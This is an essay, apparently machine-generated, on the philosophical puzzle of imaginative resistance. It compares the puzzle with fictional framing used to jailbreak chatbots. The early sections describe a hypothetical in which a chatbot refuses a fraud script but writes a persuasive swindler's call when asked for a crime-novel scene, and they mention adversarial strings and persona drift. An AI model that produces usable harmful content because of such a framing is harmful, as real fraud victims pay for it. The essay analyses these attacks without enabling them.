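# Imaginative Resistance and Fictional Framing as Moral License in People and Language Models

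## Fiction, make-believe and language models: the basics

Imaginative resistance is the difficulty that otherwise capable readers have in accepting certain claims as true within a story, especially the claim that a plainly wrong act was right. The philosopher Richard Moran named it in 1994, though David Hume had described something similar in 1757. Fiction can also affect how large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, respond to requests. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, but a request that fails when made directly sometimes succeeds as part of a story. Both cases involve a *fictional frame*, a signal that some content belongs to a story, a role or a game and that nobody should take it as fact or instruction.

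The philosopher Brian Weatherson wrote a very short story for *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* (2004), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints in its entry *Imaginative Resistance*. Jack and Jill stand arguing in the fast lane of a motorway and hold up the traffic. A driver called Craig takes a gun from his glovebox and shoots them, and the cars drive on over the bodies. Weatherson ends the story by saying that Craig did the right thing, because the couple should have argued somewhere out of the way. Readers accept that the killing happened in the story but tend to reject the verdict, although both come from the same author in the same paragraph and neither is true.

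Now suppose someone asks a chatbot for a telephone script that would get a grandmother to wire her savings to a stranger, and the chatbot declines. The person then asks for a scene from a crime novel in which a swindler phones an old woman and talks her out of her savings, with the whole call in dialogue. This time the chatbot complies, and the swindler's lines are persuasive. The example is invented, and whether a real exchange would go this way depends on the model and the wording. Still, it is odd that readers balk at a sentence that could hardly hurt anyone, while the chatbot supplies dialogue that a real swindler could use on the phone.

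### Make-believe and the author's authority

The American philosopher Kendall Walton gave the most influential account of what a fictional frame does, starting from children's games. *The Reach of Make-Believe* (Sedivy, 2021) describes his example of children in a wood who agree that tree stumps are bears. Each stump becomes a prop, an object that determines what the players are to imagine. If a stump lies under leaves next to the creek, then in the game there is a bear next to the creek, even if no child has found it, so the players can be wrong about what is true in their own game.

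Novels work in the same way on Walton's account, with the text as the prop. A reader of *Pride and Prejudice* is to imagine Lizzie Bennet poking fun at an oily suitor, and someone who imagines her smitten with him has misread the book. The rules need not be explicit, but some community must be able to enforce them if a dispute comes up. Walton calls something "fictional" when the prop prescribes imagining it. Something fictional in this sense can also be true. It is fictional in Weatherson's story that the I-95 motorway runs past Providence, and it really does. Walton originally held that such a prescription was both necessary and sufficient for something to be fictional. Sedivy reports that since 2015 he has held that it is necessary but not sufficient, which still closely ties what is true in a story to what its readers are to imagine.

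An author normally decides what the text prescribes, simply by writing it. This power is called *authorial authority*. According to *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility*, when an author says that something is so in the fiction, readers usually believe that it is so in the fiction, and they also imagine it if they are playing along. Readers accept even magical things, such as a ring that makes its wearer invisible and a Scottish village that appears and disappears every hundred years, both mentioned by Walton (1994) in *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality*.

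An author's authority over what is true in a story extends even to things the text never states. Readers often fill the gaps using what Walton calls the Reality Principle, assuming that the fictional world is as much like the real one as the text allows. Characters therefore have blood in their veins even if no sentence mentions it. But readers sometimes set the principle aside and defer to the author. In Walton's example, a medieval storyteller has a character recover after bloodletting and expects the audience to credit the treatment. A modern reader knows the treatment would not have helped, but may well accept that it does in the story, because the story could otherwise lose its point.

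The failure with Craig looks strange against this background, because readers who accept a storyteller's false medical claims will not accept false moral ones. Walton reports that he judges characters by the standards he uses in real life, and that learning what the author believed about genocide or abandoning one's children does not change his judgment.

### Author, narrator and character

How readers respond to the story about Craig depends partly on whom they take to be speaking. The author is the real person who wrote the text. The narrator, in Walton's usage, is a character in the story's world who speaks the whole text, while other characters speak only their own lines. Because narrators are characters, they can be mistaken or vile without this reflecting on the author. Readers can therefore easily take the last sentence of Weatherson's story as a callous narrator's opinion and go on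 thinking that Craig did wrong. Walton expects the same response to a line he wrote in which the narrator approves of killing a baby because she was a girl. He thinks readers would be appalled at the narrator and keep their own view of the killing.

Walton finds that he decides moral questions for himself even when a story has an omniscient narrator, one whose every report is thereby true in the story. He accepts such a narrator's word about griffins and fairies, and he sees no obvious reason why the convention could not cover morals too, since in real life children believe their parents about right and wrong and disciples believe their gurus. The resistance also occurs when there is no narrator. Walton imagines a picture of a mixed-race couple walking arm in arm, titled "Shame!". A title can normally make things true in a picture. The woman in Paul Klee's *Singer of Comic Opera*, for example,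 is a singer only because of the title. But Walton reads "Shame!" as the artist's opinion, and holds that even within the picture the couple have done nothing shameful.

People also confuse depicting something with endorsing it. A novel can simply show a murder, or it can draw the murderer so sympathetically that readers imagine seeing things his way, while the author still makes clear that he is wrong. A work endorses an outlook when it recommends that outlook for real life, as Leni Riefenstahl's *Triumph of the Will* does in celebrating the Nazi Party. Many works fall awkwardly between the two because they take a moral outlook for granted without arguing for it or even raising the subject. Hume thought that describing vicious manners without marking them as blameworthy disfigured a poem. Walton, more cautiously, thinks that leaving out the blame does not always amount to condoning the vice,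 though in some kinds of story it probably does.

The scene with Dennis depicts fraud without endorsing it. If its author added a chapter in which Dennis goes to prison and repents, the telephone call would still be just as useful to a real swindler. The dialogue is *usable content*, meaning content that works the same outside a story as inside it. Working instructions and a real person's address are other examples. Most of the philosophical literature on fiction and morality is about attitudes, and the distinction between depicting and endorsing was made for attitudes. It does little to separate usable content from other content.

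### What a language model is

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on a vast collection of documents until it is good at predicting what comes next in each of them. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model. Predicting the next line of a story requires some representation of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a passage that a base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write. Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the same job, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a passage sensibly, the model has to keep track of what Linda knows and what David wants.

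Turning a base model into a chatbot takes surprisingly few steps. Developers give it a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", put the user's message in the user's turn, and have the model predict the Assistant's reply. Then, in post-training, they adjust the model to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of the same work, concludes that a user is, in an important sense, talking to a character in an AI-generated story.

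If that is right, every exchange with a chatbot involves something like an author and a character, even when nobody has asked for fiction. The program corresponds to the author, and the Assistant is one of the many characters it can produce. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this explains, and Anthropic adds that the comparison may become less accurate as post-training gets longer and more intensive.

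Some evidence for this comes from the models' internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama answer questions in 275 roles. They recorded each model's average internal activity in each role and looked for the main way the roles differed. In all three models they found nearly the same scale, with bards and ghosts towards one end and consultants and reviewers towards the other. The ordinary Assistant was almost at the consultants' extreme. When the researchers shifted the activity slightly away from that extreme, the models took on other identities more fully. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model to the Assistant only loosely.

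This suggests two ways a chatbot could produce Dennis's telephone call. It could remain the Assistant and write lines for a swindler, much as a novelist would, or it could stop being the Assistant and answer as the swindler. The text might be identical either way. Lu and colleagues had to make a similar distinction when they scored their role-playing answers, separating those in which the model still identified itself as an AI from those in which it had fully taken on the role.

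### Refusals, jailbreaks and over-refusals

A *refusal* is a response in which a language model declines all or part of a request. Models learn to refuse during post-training, and for years developers trained them to do so fairly bluntly. According to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI traditionally taught the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. But a request often doesn't reveal the user's intent. OpenAI's announcement of a replacement method, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a party, finishing a school project or building a bomb. The request for Dennis's scene shows the same problem more clearly, since a novelist and a swindler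 could type exactly the same words.

A *jailbreak* is a way of wording a request so that a model gives what its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks have no readable meaning. Researchers have used automated search to find strings of word fragments and punctuation that make a model comply, and Marks and colleagues compare using these strings to changing a character's behaviour by intoxicating the author. A fictional frame must work differently when it succeeds, because it uses ordinary language to describe circumstances in which writing the content would be normal.

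An *over-refusal* is a refusal of a harmless request, for example when a chatbot turns down a real crime novelist. Developers can usually strengthen protection against jailbreaks by accepting more over-refusals. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in several areas, including conversations related to users' wellbeing. For the later Fable 5.1, which was more capable at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers that screen for misuse in that area. The company found no critical-severity jailbreaks and accepted that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless work.

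### "Is it all right because it is fiction?"

*Fictional license* is the claim that a fictional frame makes it permissible to produce or enjoy something otherwise impermissible. People rely on it when they defend a piece of writing as only a story. This defence conflates three questions: what an audience can imagine, what an audience is permitted to enjoy, and what a maker is permitted to produce. Answering one does little to answer the others.

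Weatherson's last sentence is hard to imagine as true, but nobody seems to think he was wrong to write it or that the encyclopedia was wrong to reprint it. With a racist joke, the trouble comes from enjoying it. Listeners understand the joke and can picture whatever it needs them to picture, but Walton observes that they may refuse to laugh because laughing would feel like agreeing. Anyone can imagine the swindler's telephone call, and audiences enjoy films about confidence tricks with a clear conscience. The open question is whether someone should give a stranger who asks the full text of a call that would work.

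That last question applies to a language model rather than to a reader. One might doubt whether a model makes fiction at all. García-Carpintero argues that making fiction is a speech act in its own right, like promising, and it is unclear whether a program can perform one. Walton rejects that view. He thinks that if the cracks in a boulder happened to spell out a story, people could read and enjoy it as a story, so on his account a chatbot's scene can serve as a prop whatever went on inside the program. On either view, the user still asks for a text and the model either supplies it or does not.

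A reader comes to a finished work, with a title page and other chapters to show how the author means the murder to be taken. If the reader refuses to go along with it, the book still exists and the reader has lost some enjoyment at most. A model that refuses leaves the scene unwritten, and one that complies gives a new text to someone who can copy out the dialogue and discard the rest. Often the user asks for nothing but the dialogue, announcing the fictional frame in the same message, and the crime novel around it may not exist. Unlike a novelist writing Dennis's call, the model has only the user's word that there is a novel.

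## What imaginative resistance is

### Hume, Walton, Moran and Gendler

Hume came to the subject in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) by asking how much a modern reader should forgive in an old book. He thinks the reader should forgive a good deal. In ancient poems, princesses fetch water from the spring and kings cook their own dinners, and Hume considers anyone shocked by this over-delicate. He compares rejecting a poem for its outdated customs to throwing out an ancestor's portrait because of the ruff. He is just as lenient about "speculative errors", meaning mistaken theories about the world, and most lenient about mistaken religion, so he thinks pagan gods do a poem little harm. A reader needs only "a certain turn of thought or imagination" to enter into such opinions.

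Hume's tolerance ends at poems in which vicious manners appear "without being marked with the proper characters of blame and disapprobation". He can excuse the poet as a product of his age, but he cannot enjoy the work. He objects when the blame is missing and he is expected to share the poet's indifference or approval, but he accepts a poem that describes cruelty and marks it as cruelty. Readers of Weatherson's story about Craig react in much the same way.

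Hume writes, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments." He gives two reasons, that he is unable to and that he ought not to, and philosophers still disagree about which one explains the resistance.

Hume had asked whether a reader could share a poem's sentiments and enjoy it. In *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), Walton connected Hume's remarks with a different question, that of what is true in a story. He suggested that readers are less willing to let a fictional world differ from the real one morally than in other ways. By 1994 he had come to think that this point was largely independent of Hume's, though he suspected that Hume had it vaguely in mind.

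Moran's 1994 paper grew out of a 1992 conference talk, and Walton's 1994 article grew out of his commentary on that talk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moran's main purpose was to criticise Walton's theory of the emotions people feel about fiction. Moran's example is a version of *Macbeth* in which the facts of Duncan's murder are unchanged, but the audience is to imagine that the murder was "unfortunate only for having interfered with Macbeth's sleep". An actor could easily play a Macbeth who thinks so, but it is much harder to accept that he would be right in the world of the play.

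Gendler (2000) gave the puzzle its usual name in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*. She asked why people find it harder to imagine worlds they consider morally deviant than worlds with flying cars or talking mice, which readers accept without trouble. She used the term "doubling of the narrator" for what happens when a reader meets a sentence that approves of slavery or infanticide. The reader, who had been attending to the events, now notices that somebody with opinions is telling the story, and wants to reply, "That's what you think."

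### Four puzzles about one sentence

Most of the later discussion uses two examples. One is Walton's sentence about infanticide, which states that Giselda, in killing her baby, "did the right thing; after all, it was a girl". The other is *Death on a Freeway*, Weatherson's story about Craig, which he used to separate four questions that earlier writers had tended to treat as one.

The *imaginative puzzle* is why readers do not imagine what they are asked to imagine. Readers of *Death on a Freeway* imagine the story as told until the last sentence and then stop.

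The *fictionality puzzle* is the question of why the author's word fails to make the claim true in the story. Weatherson called it the "alethic" puzzle, from the Greek word for truth, and Walton later renamed it. Drawing on a suggestion by the philosopher Derek Matravers, Liao and Gendler say in *The Problem of Imaginative Resistance* that readers accept only that, in the story, the narrator believes the claim. The sentence still gives *Death on a Freeway* a narrator with ugly opinions whom nobody had noticed before.

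Whether a reader can imagine something and whether it is true in the story are separate puzzles. A person can imagine something that is not true in a story. Someone upset by the end of *Romeo and Juliet* may vividly picture Juliet waking in time, while knowing that in the play she does not. Something can also be true in a story when a reader cannot imagine it. *Imaginative and Fictionality Failure* (Stear, 2015) discusses a story about a supervillain, Dr. Quantum, who uses quantum physics to be in two distant places at once. A reader called Amilie knows no quantum mechanics and cannot imagine how anything could do this, but Dr. Quantum is still in two places in the story. Amilie has difficulty because she doesn't know quantum mechanics, whereas readers of *Death on a Freeway* understand its last sentence completely.

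Philosophers disagree about how closely the two puzzles are connected. Walton finds the fictionality puzzle more interesting, because he thinks it is for psychologists to explain when and why people refuse to imagine things. Kathleen Stock denies that there is a fictionality puzzle. On her theory, what is true in a story is exactly what its author intended readers to imagine. If an author sincerely intended readers to imagine that Giselda did right, then in that story she did, and the only thing left to explain is why readers don't imagine it. Stock's theory therefore gives authors a power that readers of the Giselda sentence seem to deny them.

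The first of Weatherson's other two questions, the *phenomenological puzzle*, is why the last line of *Death on a Freeway* jars when the others do not. Gendler calls this effect "pop-out". The second, the *aesthetic puzzle*, is why such a line makes a story worse as a piece of writing. Liao and Gendler think readers would prefer the story without its last sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways a line could do this damage. The verdict may not fit the events described, which is a fault of construction, or readers may find the very idea of playing along repulsive, as they might with a story that glorified white supremacy. Hume's complaint about deformed poems seems closer to the second.

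Some readers may enjoy the last sentence of *Death on a Freeway* as a deadpan joke about impatient drivers. They are reading it as irony, which Stear excludes from the puzzle, along with the opinions of characters and unreliable narrators. In a genuine case, the best interpretation of the work is that its author is trying to make the claim true in the story, but the attempt fails even for a reader who has understood the whole work.

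The failure also has to last. Authors often confuse readers on purpose for a few pages, an effect that Liao calls "hermeneutic recalibration". In a magical realist novel, the statement that a character was literally washed into the world on a tide of tears may confuse readers until they see that this world has its own rules. Craig's story has no such rules to discover, and its last line is just as hard to accept on a second reading.

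An author can often remove the resistance by adding to the story. In Stear's continuation of the Giselda sentence, a Patriarchy Party has seized power and forces all girls into sexual slavery, and Giselda feels sick as she kills her daughter. Most readers can now accept that she did the right thing, terrible as it was. So readers resist the idea that she was right simply because the baby was a girl, in a world otherwise like ours, rather than the bare idea that a mother could be right to kill her baby.

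Stear adds that reading the longer version does not make the original sentence easier to accept. He compares it with an old riddle in which a boy's father has just died, yet a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. Anyone who learns that the surgeon is the boy's mother will never find the riddle puzzling again, but the Giselda sentence remains hard to accept even for readers who can think of circumstances that would excuse her.

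### Reactions that resemble it

People recoil from stories for many reasons, and disgust is probably the most common. The most gruesome detail in *Death on a Freeway* is that the other drivers drive over the bodies, which Weatherson calls a "new speed hump". Readers may wince at this, but they accept that it happened, and the sentence they do reject contains no gore. In *Imaginative Resistance and Modal Knowledge*, Nolan calls resistance "mundane" when it comes from nausea, boredom or confusion. For example, many people never imagine the events in the second half of *War and Peace* simply because they stopped reading before they reached it.

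Disagreeing with a work's message is also different from imaginative resistance, because a message is about the real world. Walton observes that if the moral of a story is that slavery is acceptable, people object to it just as they would to a newspaper editorial. They can do this while accepting everything that happens in the story. For example, a reader of a fable in which every idle animal starves can accept that the animals were idle and starved, and still deny that poor people deserve to go hungry. Resistance can also occur without an objectionable message. Readers don't think Weatherson was recommending the murder of people who hold up traffic, but they still find his last sentence hard to accept.

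Resistance is harder to distinguish from difficulty with a villain's point of view. A reader may refuse to imagine being a murderer, yet readily accept that in the novel he enjoys killing and may also be wrong to. Walton therefore treats this reluctance as a separate matter. Moran does not separate the two so sharply. He distinguishes hypothetical imagination, which works out what would follow if something were true, from dramatic imagination, which is more like rehearsing a part, and he thinks resistance involves both. Elisabeth Camp goes further and argues that readers resist a perspective, meaning a way of noticing, explaining and responding to things.

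Camp and Moran are surely right that readers do more with a novel than collect the facts in it. But a reader can find a murderer's outlook unbearable even if the author hasn't failed at anything. The author's authority is in question only if readers are also supposed to accept that the murderer is right.

Supposing something requires much less of people than imagining it. A philosophy teacher can tell a class to suppose that Giselda did the right thing. The students can then work out that a neighbour who stopped her would have prevented a right action, and they need not feel any resistance. Gendler places imagination between belief and supposition. People can imagine, but not believe, what they take to be false, and imagining involves a kind of engaged participation that supposing does not. If resistance comes from that participation, we would expect the students to have no trouble with the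 exercise.

### Beyond plain moral wrongs

Readers can also resist claims about humor and beauty, although Hume and most of the first modern discussions limited the resistance to moral claims. Walton imagines a story in which a comedian tells a feeble knock-knock joke. The caller is "Cow says", and the punchline is "No, a cow says moo." The author can make the audience in the story weep with laughter, but cannot persuade readers that the joke is hilarious. Something similar happens when novelists print their own verses and describe them as haunting. Nolan remarks that readers will believe the other characters were moved, but may not accept that clumsy verse is beautiful even in the story.

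In 2002 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed cases that have nothing to do with taste or value. In one, Sally is holding a maple leaf with five jagged points, and the author declares the leaf oval. Weatherson added many more. In a variation on *Don Quixote*, Quixote's favourite piece of furniture is a television that nobody could tell from an ordinary knife. In another case, workers couple extra carriages to a train but they do not become part of it. An author who has described a thing in enough detail apparently can no longer decide certain other things about it, such as whether it is funny, what shape it is, or whether it is a television.

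These cases may not all belong together. In the joke case, a reader can easily reply "That's what you think" and conclude that the narrator has a poor sense of humour. In the leaf case, there is hardly an opinion to attribute to anyone, and a reader may just wonder whether the narrator knows what "oval" means. Nolan notes that the boundaries of these cases are disputed, although at least some of them baffle many readers. Gendler put moral cases at the centre in 2000. In *Imaginative Resistance Revisited* (2006), she still defended much of that account, but treated resistance as a special case of a more general breakdown, in which an author follows the usual conventions for making something true in a story but engaged readers do not imagine it.

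The examples so far all involve claims that readers think are false. Mahtani, in *Imaginative Resistance Without Conflict*, argues that imaginative resistance doesn't require this. In her story, Lucy is friends with a happily married couple, Paddy and Patricia, and one day sees Paddy holding hands with another woman. After much agonising, she tells Patricia. Paddy explains, truthfully, that he was comforting a friend, but Patricia doesn't believe him and makes him leave. He kills himself, Patricia dies of depression, and their two children go into care. Lucy wonders whether she did the right thing, and the author ends by stating that she did, because honesty was right despite the consequences.

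Mahtani has no settled view about whether Lucy was right, and finds that the author cannot settle it for her by declaring that she was. Yet if an author writes that packs of wolves were roaming the towns of England by 2010, Mahtani accepts this at once as true in the story. When she changes the ending so that the author declares Lucy's action wrong, she resists that verdict too. Hidden beliefs could therefore explain both reactions only if she secretly held two contradictory ones, that Lucy was wrong and that Lucy was right. Mahtani allows that other readers may be sure about Lucy, and suggests that they choose a case that leaves them undecided.

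Lucy's story provokes a milder reaction than Giselda's. Nothing in it is repellent, and an undecided reader might have no trouble imagining that Lucy was right. But the example shows that an author's word can fail to settle a moral question even when readers have no contrary answer of their own. It therefore bears more directly on the fictionality puzzle than on the imaginative one.

Readers also accept some moral outlooks that they would reject if they thought about them. Bradford Skow gives the example of *My Side of the Mountain*, Jean Craighead George's 1959 children's novel. Fourteen-year-old Sam Gribley runs away from New York to live in a hollow tree in the Catskills. His father comes looking for him only after several months, is impressed by what he finds, and goes home the next day without him. When Skow first read the book, he saw nothing wrong with this. He suspects that most readers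 react the same way, although many would call it bad parenting if asked. On his view, readers resist a moral judgment only when the question of its correctness is salient to them and they think it incorrect. The Giselda sentence almost inevitably makes that question salient because it contains little besides the moral judgment.

Television audiences now regularly feel affection for characters whom they plainly see to be blameable, though Hume said that readers could not. He complained of such "rough heroes" in Homer and the Greek tragedians. The philosopher Anne Eaton revived his term for protagonists such as Walter White, the chemistry teacher who makes and sells drugs in *Breaking Bad*, and Hannibal Lecter in *The Silence of the Lambs*. Adriana Clavel-Vazquez later refined Eaton's definition. In her version, a rough hero has grave vices that are integral to his personality, and he does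 wrong intentionally. His remorse is not central to the plot, the audience is not supposed to forgive him or blame his circumstances, and his good qualities do not outweigh the bad ones. Eaton thinks viewers feel some resistance to such a man and then overcome it, and that bringing them to this point is an artistic achievement.

This is evidence against what Hume said about affection, but much weaker evidence against what he said about approval. Viewers can hope that Walter White gets away and still think he is a murderer. If the writers had ended the series with a caption stating that he was right to poison a child, most of those viewers would presumably have refused to accept it.

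Clavel-Vazquez argues that audiences are less forgiving of immoral female characters than of male ones. She considers characters such as Amy Dunne in *Gone Girl* and Claire Underwood in *House of Cards*, and finds that either viewers fail to side with them or the women are less wicked than their male counterparts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests Villanelle, the assassin in *Killing Eve*, as a possible exception. Clavel-Vazquez's explanation is that a rough heroine breaks gender norms as well as moral ones, and that sexist bias makes the audience's resistance harder to overcome. A handful of characters is weak evidence for this, and the shortage of rough heroines might be due as much to what writers and studios choose to make. If she is right, though, some of the resistance that viewers take for a moral response is discomfort with women who break gender norms.

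## Why readers resist: the rival explanations

Hume said both that he could not share a poet's vicious sentiments and that he ought not to, and most modern explanations build on one of these two claims. Gendler coined the name "cantian" for the view that readers can't imagine what the author asks of them, and "wontian" for the view that they won't. A smaller group, the eliminativists, denies that there is anything peculiar to explain. Several recent proposals don't fit neatly into any of these groups.

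### Readers who can't

Walton's explanation starts from the fact that moral facts depend on other facts. An act is wrong because of something else about it, for example that it was the deliberate killing of a newborn child, and if two acts were alike in every other way, one could not be right and the other wrong. Walton adds that people cannot imagine these relations of dependence being different from what they take them to be, or perhaps cannot fully understand what that would be like. Readers think the killing in the Giselda sentence could never be right, so they cannot imagine that she did right, and they will not accept that it is true in the story either.

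Walton called this only his best suspicion. The standard objection is that people imagine impossible things without much trouble, such as a prince who turns into a frog and is still the same person. Franzén, in *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance* (2021), reports Walton's later reply that certain relations of dependence block imagination, but impossibility in general does not. This leaves open which relations block imagination and why they do.

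Yablo's answer relies on "grokking" concepts, which people apply partly by how things strike them, as when they look at a leaf to tell whether it is oval. On his view, whether such a concept applies in an imagined scene depends on how the scene would strike us as we actually are, whatever the people in the story feel. In his example of a monster truck rally at sunset, the author can stipulate the trucks and the sunset, but readers won't take her word that last year's deathmatch was profound. If rightness works the same way, the author can't make Giselda's act right, because it strikes readers as wrong.

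Franzén objects to this with Yablo's own contrast between "oval" and "irksome". Whatever irks us is irksome, so our reactions settle the question. Yablo holds that with "oval", our reactions only give us access to a shape that is there anyway. But then an author should be able to write a story in which the leaf is oval and our eyes would mislead us. Yablo does say that readers who insist on judging for themselves will distrust anyone who tells them the answer, but this explains their suspicion better than it explains the author's failure.

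Weatherson's explanation does without reactions. He calls his principle Virtue, from the phrase "in virtue of". Some claims can be true only because more basic facts make them true. If a story is about those basic facts, then such a claim is true in the story only if something among them makes it true. Applied to Craig's shooting of Jack and Jill, the principle works like this:

1. "Craig did the right thing" needs support from more basic facts. If the shooting was right, something else about it made it right, for example that it saved lives.
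2. The story is about those more basic facts. The author describes where the couple stood, what Craig took to be holding up the traffic, what he did and what happened next.
3. By the principle, then, something in these events has to make the shooting right.
4. Nothing does. The couple were in the way, Craig blamed them for the delay, and the cars got moving again, but none of this is a reason to kill two people.
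5. Readers may not add a reason of their own. They could imagine that Jack and Jill were about to shoot everyone in sight and that Craig fired in self-defence, but Weatherson thinks they would then be imagining a different story. He holds that a story comes with an unspoken "That's all".
6. So it is not true in the story that Craig did the right thing, and readers who try to imagine it have nothing to build it from.

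Yablo's oval leaf and Weatherson's knife-like television fail in the same way, because being oval and being a television also depend on more basic facts. Weatherson thinks authors can settle whatever basic facts they like, but know no better than their readers which concepts then apply. He also separates the two main puzzles. According to Stear, he holds that a claim fails to be true in the story when it breaks real dependences, and that readers fail to imagine it when it breaks dependences they believe in. On this view, a reader with mistaken moral beliefs might be unable to imagine something that is true in the story.

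Franzén thinks the principle predicts resistance where there isn't any. He believes that a human person is a living human body. In Dante's *Inferno* a person is an immaterial soul, so different basic facts make someone a person, yet Franzén accepts this without difficulty. A defender of Weatherson could answer that Dante adds souls to his world, whereas Craig's story adds nothing that would help Craig. But this answer works only if readers think a soul would be enough to make a person, and Franzén's example is a reader who thinks persons are bodies and still accepts Dante's story.

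Jonathan Weinberg and Aaron Meskin look for the cause of resistance in the reader's mind. They propose that the mind stores beliefs and imaginings separately, and that a moral judgment system operates on both. When a reader reaches the Giselda sentence, one mechanism adds "Giselda did the right thing" to the imaginings because the author wrote it. The moral system processes the description of the killing and adds the opposite judgment. Another mechanism, which keeps the stores consistent, detects the conflict and cancels the author's claim. This account needs no assumptions about what morality really depends on, and it allows for a reader who approves of infanticide and feels no resistance.

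Readers do accept some stories that should set off such a conflict. Weinberg and Meskin reply that in those cases one of the two systems is temporarily inactive. Unless they can say beforehand when this will happen, their reply could explain almost any result. The example of Lucy, who told her friend about the supposed affair, is another difficulty. If a reader is undecided about her, their moral system has presumably produced no verdict that could conflict with the author's, yet Mahtani resisted the author's verdict. Stear, defending his own account against the same example, says that if even a morally omniscient reader found the case unclear, there would be no fact about whether Lucy did right, and the author would be wrong to assert one. This doesn't help Weinberg and Meskin much, because they are describing the minds of ordinary readers.

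### Readers who won't

Gendler thinks readers can imagine things just as impossible as a virtuous infanticide. To show this, she wrote *The Tower of Goldbach*, a story named after the conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. In the story, God, angry at human arrogance, makes twelve no longer the sum of two primes. Mathematicians then search for the twelve righteous souls needed to have the decree lifted. They find five in one town and seven in another, but this does not give them twelve. In the end, twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven.

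She argues that readers can follow this because they attend to one thing at a time. During God's outburst, they think of "twelve is the sum of two primes" mainly as something that people are too proud of knowing. By the end of the search, they think of twelve as the number of souls that God requires. Each step is coherent enough for readers to follow, so they accept the contradiction without having to consider all of it at once.

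Gendler argues that if readers can imagine the impossibility in *The Tower of Goldbach*, then impossibility isn't what stops them in the Giselda case, so they must be unwilling. This does not quite follow. *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* agrees that impossibility alone cannot explain the resistance, but still attributes it to an inability. *The Tower of Goldbach* rules out only the crudest version of the cantian view, on which impossibility alone is the explanation.

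Gendler's positive explanation starts from what readers bring into a story and what they take out of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an imaginary realist novel, *Doctors*, set in a San Francisco hospital. Its readers import the laws of physics and the weather of Northern California without being told to. They also take things from the story as true of, or usable in, the real world, which philosophers call *export*. A reader of *Doctors* may learn that Graves' disease can appear both as an overactive thyroid and as an inflammation of the eyes, or that a thyroid can grow back after a surgeon removes all of it. She accepts these facts on the author's word, as she might from a friend who was a nurse. She may also become convinced that workplace romances get complicated because she has seen several go wrong in the book, although nobody in it says so.

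Now suppose the author writes that a surgeon did the right thing in letting a patient die, because the patient was only a girl. The reader has been exporting medical facts from the novel and feels that the author means her to export this too. Gendler gives two reasons why moral claims seem meant for export. People often think that a moral claim holds in every possible world if it holds at all, so one that is true in the novel should also be true in the real world. People also disagree about morals, so the reader can't assume that the author is making this up, as she would with a talking mouse. She refuses to imagine the claim because she does not want to see real girls that way.

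The argument assumes that accepting a moral outlook in a story brings one close to accepting it in life. *Morality Tales* (2011), a post on the academics' blog Crooked Timber, disputes this, contending that people's fictional and actual moral horizons "go their separate ways all the time". Franzén objects that Gendler's two reasons apply equally to the nature of persons, since people disagree about it and the right answer presumably holds in every possible world. Yet he reads Dante without feeling that he must resist. Gendler could reply, as she suggests in places, that moral claims differ because they involve a perspective on things. The explanation would then depend on what a moral perspective is and why readers guard it, and export would be only part of it.

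Unwillingness also explains the imaginative puzzle better than the fictionality puzzle, since readers can refuse to picture an event and still grant that it took place. A reader's refusal to imagine that the surgeon was right therefore doesn't by itself explain why he isn't right in the novel. In her 2006 revision, Gendler put less weight on desire and more on the principles that make things true in fiction. Liao and Gendler describe the resulting view as a mixture in which the classic cases do involve an impossibility, roughly for Weatherson's reasons, but the impossibility arises from the reader's refusal to take on attitudes that could affect her attitudes to real people.

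Gregory Currie attributes resistance to a limit on what readers can imagine wanting. He distinguishes belief-like imagining, as when a reader imagines Don Quixote attacking a windmill, from desire-like imagining, which resembles wanting rather than believing. People can easily imagine in the belief-like way what they do not believe, but Currie thinks that desire-like imagining requires a real desire to draw on. He also thinks that judging something good involves wanting it, and that the same connection holds in imagination. To imagine that Giselda did right, readers would therefore have to imagine, in the desire-like way, wanting baby girls killed. They resist because they have no such desire to draw on.

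Approval and desire may not be so closely tied, since a woman can think it right to report her brother's fraud without wanting to. Dustin Stokes's version handles this case better because it replaces desires with values, which he understands as desires about what to desire, and the sister may well wish that she wanted to report him. Neither version explains the oval leaf, because nobody needs to want anything to imagine a leaf as oval. For this reason *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* rejects any explanation that rests on a special attitude to morals. Currie's defenders would have to say that the leaf is a different phenomenon.

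### Those who deny the puzzle

In 2005 Kathleen Stock argued that readers fail to imagine the Giselda sentence because they do not understand what would make it true. Without context, a reader has to think of circumstances in which the killing would be right, and usually can't. A suitable context, such as the threat of slavery, removes the difficulty. On this view, authors keep their full authority, and readers fail because they happen to lack information.

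The usual reply to Stock, Weatherson's "That's all," is that the puzzle concerns the sentence without any such context. Stear adds that readers can think of excuses for Giselda. Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which many of those puzzled by Giselda already know, provides one when Sethe kills her two-year-old daughter to save her from slavers. Franzén objects that readers can resist what they understand completely. He imagines a novel about Nelson Mandela whose author declares that the struggle against apartheid was wrong. A historian who has written several books on apartheid would know exactly what this meant and still reject it.

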